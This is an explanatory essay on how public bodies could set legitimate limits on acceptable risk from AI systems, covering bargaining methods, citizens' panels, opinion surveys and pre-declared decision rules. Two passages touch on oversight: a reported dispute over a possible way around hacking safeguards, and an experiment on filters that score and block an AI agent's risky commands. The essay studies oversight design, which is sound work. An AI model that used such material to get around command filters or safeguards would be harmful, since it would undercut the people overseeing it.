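| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

The basic method works as follows:

1. Propose a mixture and ask the stakeholders about it, one at a time, until somebody says no.
2. Find out exactly which mixtures that person would accept. To do this, blend an option she rejects with one she accepts, and keep halving the range until you find the point where her answer changes. A few such points determine the whole boundary between what she accepts and what she rejects.
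3. Look for a new mixture that satisfies everyone whose boundary you have learned, and return to step 1.
4. Stop when everybody accepts, or when no mixture fits the boundaries.

Choo and colleagues prove that the method always finds an acceptable mixture if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. With n stakeholders, m options and scores that come in steps of size ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/ε). A randomised version is just as reliable and, when there are many stakeholders and few options, on average learns the boundaries of only a small share of the stakeholders. But any method that is always correct must ask a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, which is manageable for a committee of 20 but not for a city.

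The guarantee also depends on each stakeholder's scores and minimum staying fixed. Choo and colleagues assume they do, and leave noisy or context-dependent judgements to future work. The experiments on preference reversal and framing suggest that real answers would often change with the wording. One mistaken "no" during the halving step could put a boundary in the wrong place, and the method might then report that no acceptable mixture exists when one does. The method also does not deal with stakeholders who lie to get a better result.

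The method also assumes that stakeholders judge a mixture by its average score. Suppose the AI system in the three-group example has a 2% chance of causing the harm, while a fallback system has none. If the risk is proportional to use, sending 5% of the work to the AI system lowers the chance to 0.1%, which all three groups can accept. The city could instead draw lots, with a 5% chance of using the AI system for everything. The chance of harm before the draw is also 0.1%, so the method treats the two plans alike. But if the draw selects the AI system, the cautious group will face a 2% risk, 20 times its limit, and will have good reason to object.

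Splitting the work avoids that problem but does not always reduce the risk. If an attacker needs only one successful use of a model to cause a disaster, sending that model less work may do little to reduce the risk.

The method can still be useful when no mixture satisfies everyone. Without further questions, it can identify a small set of stakeholders, no larger than the number of options, whose requirements are enough to prove that no mixture will work. Suppose the bold group insists that the AI system do at least 10% of the work, because otherwise the project isn't worth the money. At that share the chance of harm is 0.2%, which the cautious group rejects, so more bargaining over the same two systems would be a waste of time. But if engineers could halve the AI system's risk to 1%, it could do 10% of the work at a 0.1% chance of harm, and all three groups could accept the plan.

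## Procedures that could make a threshold legitimate

If engineers cannot find a plan that all three groups accept, the city still has to set a limit, and it can do so in a way that gives people who wanted a different one a reason to go along with it. A limit's legitimacy is separate from its correctness, so even a correct limit may not be legitimate if an engineer picks it in private. The city can't simply defer to the company, which doesn't bear most of the possible losses, and it can't derive the limit from residents' measured risk attitudes, because the measurements change with the method.

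### Five tests of a procedure

A procedure is more likely to produce a legitimate limit if it passes five tests:

- public reasons: the body that sets the limit publishes its argument in enough detail for others to dispute it;
- a voice for those exposed: people whom the system could harm take part in the decision or choose those who do, even if they never use the system;
- independence: nobody who profits from a release has a vote on the limit;
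- appeal: people who think the body broke its rules or ignored evidence can take the decision to somebody else;
- scheduled revision: the limit comes up for review on a fixed date, so those who lost can try again.

Governments, like companies, can fail these tests. In June 2026 an American export control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to its newly released models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials cited a possible way around the safeguards against hacking, which Anthropic disputed. Domino and Weedon (2026) write in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence and later lifted the restrictions. Outsiders could not tell whether the suspension was justified.

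Experts broadly support several of these tests. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 people, most of them invited through a network that advises the OECD, to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof, meaning frequently updated | 1.47 |
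| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The panels in the fourth statement would include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people. The respondents are experts who might be invited to join such panels, so their enthusiasm isn't surprising. They also rated input from AI companies (1.12) above input from the general public (0.66). A panel on which companies vote would fail the test of independence, though companies could still give evidence.

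### A regulator or a legislature

Koessler and colleagues' preference for regulators is easy to understand. A regulator can bind every developer, has no product to sell, and acts under a law passed by elected representatives. It usually has to publish its reasons, and courts can review its decisions. It is less good at giving the people exposed to the risk a say, since it can choose a number first and ask for comments afterwards, as nuclear regulators did.

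A legislature has a stronger claim to speak for the exposed public, but elections are a poor way to measure how much AI risk voters would accept. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues (Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Most of those who thought extinction likely therefore ranked other issues higher, so a politician who supported a very loose limit might lose few votes even among them.

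The legislature could set the level of risk itself and leave the regulator to apply it. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind any such level: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. If a law requires the regulator to allow only "acceptable" risk, officials have to settle all three. If the legislature instead sets a limit of 2% at the water works and requires 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, it settles the argument between Ana, Ben and Cora, and voters know that legislators are responsible for the decision.

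A legislature can also protect people who have little voice. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on risk to people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Experts can estimate a risk without deciding whether it is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard risk management sequence in which an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, and finally compares them with the criteria. These steps can be divided between different people. At the water works, testers would report a harm rate of 1% with an interval from 0.3% to 2.3%, and an elected committee would decide whether to accept it.

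In many companies, the same leadership oversees both steps. For at least one of the frameworks they assessed, Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that the developer had asked the public or regulators what levels of risk they consider acceptable.

Even separate experts can influence the decision without meaning to. Suppose the testers report only the top of their interval, 2.3%, to be on the safe side. Ana would then vote against a system she would have approved on the full evidence, and might not realise that the testers' caution had changed her vote. Experts should therefore report the whole range and leave any safety margin to the committee.

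They also need to estimate something the committee can use. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the risks if current trends continued, and above 5% for all 24 even with practical safeguards. But the examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the other example. A legislature could not compare a probability that covers both with a limit on deaths.

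Estimating risk can never be fully separated from setting the limit, because somebody has to decide which harms to estimate. Domino and Weedon argue that supposedly objective risks depend on human choices about what to name, measure and address. The body that sets the limit should therefore also approve the list of harms, after hearing from the people exposed to them.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen partly by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended changing the country's abortion law in 2017. Parliament then called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018.

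A panel would give the people exposed to the risk a direct say in an AI threshold. It would be independent of developers if organisers excluded anyone with a financial interest. Panel members would also have time to notice inconsistencies in their answers. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, most of the students who had reversed their preferences changed an answer once they understood the conflict. A panel could see the same risk described as lives saved and as lives lost, then discuss any differences in their answers.

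A small random panel can misrepresent the population by chance. Suppose 60% of a city would accept a 1% limit and 40% would reject it. In a random panel of 25, a majority would reject the limit about 15% of the time, before any discussion. With 100 members, this would happen about 2% of the time. Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of speakers and briefing papers, so the developer and the system's critics should both be able to challenge these papers.

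A panel also has no continuing responsibility for the limit it sets, because it disbands and residents who later suffer harm cannot vote its members out. It should therefore recommend a limit to a legislature or regulator, which should have to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing. The legislature or regulator would also remain in place to hear appeals and revise the limit.

### What opinion surveys ask about AI risk

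Surveys reach many more people than panels do, and recent ones show strong support for caution. In late 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, polled 1,928 UK adults. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products "until they are proved to be safe, even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules.

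The 89% is hard to turn into a threshold. No amount of testing can prove that a system will never do harm, so a literal reading would block every system, and most respondents probably had some lower standard in mind. The only downside the question mentioned was delay. Fewer people might have chosen caution if the pollsters had added that a delay would lead to deaths, or had asked whether to hold back a life-saving product over a 1-in-a-million risk. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them.

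Forced-choice questions avoid that last problem. For Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, and respondents favoured safety over economic opportunity in all six forced choices. In the United States, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But the UK answers don't show how much economic opportunity respondents would give up for safety, and a system with an off switch can still do harm before anyone turns it off.

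Surveys can vary several features of a policy at once. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose between two proposals. Each aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", at the national or international level. This design could measure a risk limit if the proposals also stated the probability of harm and the size of the benefit.

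*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey question closest to one about accepting risk. In June 2025, 488 German adults read a story about a tenant and a landlord who consult AI tools about their dispute and then go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the benefits of using AI for each task "outweigh the risks". The average was 3.29 for legal consultation and 3.28 for mediation, slightly toward agreement.

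EU law treats mediation as high-risk and consultation as lower-risk, but the respondents hardly distinguished between them. They may have disagreed with the law, or the two tasks may have seemed alike because both appeared in one story about a rental dispute. A story about a criminal trial might have produced lower ratings. The ratings also combine beliefs about risk with willingness to accept it. Someone who answers 4 may think that AI seldom makes mistakes, or may expect many mistakes and accept them because the advice is cheaper.

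None of these questions asks for the highest probability of harm that people would accept. And when pollsters ask how likely a disaster is, the answers depend on who responds and what counts as a disaster. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. The 89 people who answered both times had chosen to attend, and the question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction if AI development continued unimpeded. Their answers can't be compared directly with a poll of voters about extinction alone.

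A large random sample doesn't remove these effects. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points for its survey of 2,000 American adults, but that margin covers only sampling error. In DeKay's framing experiment, a change of wording moved answers by 10 to 24 points.

### Checking the whole range of answers

A public body does not always have to decide which way of asking is right. It can ask in several ways, keep every answer, and see whether the verdict changes:

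1. Choose several questions that seem reasonable, including different wordings of the same choice.
2. Convert each answer into a limit on the probability of harm.
3. Compare the system's estimated risk, including its uncertainty, with each limit.
4. If the system passes or fails under every limit, use that verdict. If the verdict depends on the question, send the decision to an elected body.

Suppose a city is considering two AI systems, Alder and Birch, for its electricity network. Either would save each household $60 a year but might cause a two-day blackout. Extensive testing puts the yearly chance of a blackout at 0.1% for Alder and 1% for Birch, with little uncertainty. Officials ask a panel of residents four questions.

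One question is how much compensation each household would want for a 1% yearly chance of a blackout. The typical answer is $75. If compensation rises in proportion to the chance, the $60 saving would make up for a 0.8% yearly chance (60/75 of 1%).

| Question | Highest acceptable chance | Alder, 0.1% | Birch, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between plans described by years without a blackout | 1.6% | Pass | Pass |
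| Choose between the same plans described by years with a blackout | 1.2% | Pass | Pass |
| Name the compensation you would want | 0.8% | Pass | Fail |
| Name the highest chance you would accept | 0.4% | Pass | Fail |

The panel's answers differ by a factor of four, but Alder passes under all of them, so officials don't need to know the residents' true risk attitude, or even whether they have one.

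Whether Birch passes depends on which question the panel is asked. More tests would not help, because the testers already know Birch's risk well. Averaging the four limits would give exactly 1%, so Birch would just pass, but it would fail if a fifth question produced a limit slightly below 1%. Averaging also gives each question equal weight, which nothing in the panel's answers justifies.

The city council should therefore vote in public on whether to accept a 1% chance of a blackout to save $60, and explain its choice. It could also ask the engineers to improve Birch first. If they got the risk below 0.4%, Birch would pass under every question and the council would not need to vote.

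The check uses the panel's typical answers, so it does not show that residents agree with one another. If a cautious third of the panel gave limits between 0.05% and 0.2%, their verdict on even Alder would depend on which question they were asked, and the city would have to decide how to treat this minority. The result also depends on which questions officials include. A company could leave out the strictest question, or an opponent could add an extreme one to force a vote on every system. An independent body should therefore choose the questions before anyone knows how the systems performed.

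### Declaring the rule before seeing the results

Once the test results are known, everyone can see which rule would favour them. Birch's developer would argue that residents reveal their real preferences when they choose between plans, while its opponents would prefer the limit that residents named directly. Koessler and colleagues list preventing such motivated reasoning as one advantage of risk thresholds.

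An experiment by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, shows how a verdict can depend on a choice that looks technical. The experiment tested whether two filters were safe enough to add to an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. A second model scores how risky each command is, and each filter refuses commands with high scores and lets the agent try something else.

They declared in advance that a filter would pass if they could be 95% confident that harmful commands occurred in at most 25% of tasks and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They had records of 7,200 tasks run without a filter, but these could not show what the agent would do after a refusal, so the records alone gave only a range of possible results for each filter.

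| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, from records alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate, after rerunning the blocked tasks | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

Both ranges include the 25% limit, so the researchers reran the blocked tasks from the point of refusal, and the new estimates were enough to decide whether each filter passed. If they had instead treated each refusal as the end of the task, filter 1's estimated harm rate would have been 24.45%, and they would have approved it if they took that figure at face value. Someone who had already seen the results and wanted filter 1 to pass could have defended this simpler method as reasonable.

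Zhao and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose a definition of loss, a value for stopped tasks or a margin that favours approval. They recommend declaring these choices and the decision rule before reading the results. Whether a system passes can also depend on what the testers record. For a filter that ended tasks instead of allowing another attempt, testers could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% if they recorded when each harm occurred, and at most 15.9% if they did not. Under a 10% limit, the filter would pass only if they had recorded the timing.

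Before the final tests for Alder and Birch, the city should publish the four questions, the method for converting the answers into limits, the required confidence and the rule for calling a vote. If the tests reveal a harm that nobody anticipated, the city could change the rule, but it should also publish the verdict under the old rule and explain the difference. It should state in advance who may change the rule, because otherwise the exception could be used to get around the limits.

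### Speed, expertise, capture and people abroad

AI companies release models much faster than public bodies usually make decisions. But a panel or legislature can set limits in advance for kinds of harm, such as blackouts or attacks on hospitals, so that only cases like Birch need a new vote. This works less well when a model creates a new kind of harm. A regulator would then need the power to suspend a release at once. It should have to publish its reasons soon afterward, and the suspension should expire unless an elected body renews it.

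Some participants in Schuett and colleagues' study doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. That is a reason to have experts estimate the risk, but not to have them set the threshold, and ordinary people do know something about what could go wrong. Kieslich and colleagues sorted their respondents' worries about AI legal advice into 17 kinds of risk, including one-sided accounts from users and a rise in lawsuits because documents had become so easy to draft. People find small probabilities hard to grasp, so a panel would need help understanding the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

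Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to deal with. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, 84% of people were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, private-sector respondents supported less strongly than others the idea that companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, giving it an average rating of 0.5, compared with 1.33 among the rest.

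A captured regulator could declare a loose limit in advance and follow it faithfully. Publishing the limit would at least make that visible, and if people exposed to the risk could appeal as well as companies, someone with a reason to challenge a loose limit could do so. In a late 2024 NatCen survey of British adults, 65% said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human. An appeal against a threshold would have to work differently, since the people at risk may not have been harmed yet. Consumer groups or local councils could appeal on their behalf. If separate bodies estimated the risk and set the limit, a company would also have to influence both.

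People abroad have the weakest position in all these procedures. Someone could use a model released in California to attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients cannot vote in California or sit on its panels. Even international consultations may leave them out. About 61% of the experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Governments could agree on a common maximum risk, and the experts favoured harmonising thresholds internationally, with an average rating of 1.14. Until governments agree, a regulator can count deaths abroad equally in its estimates, invite evidence from other countries and let foreign groups appeal. These steps would give people abroad some influence, but the country that hosts the developer would still decide how much risk they bear.
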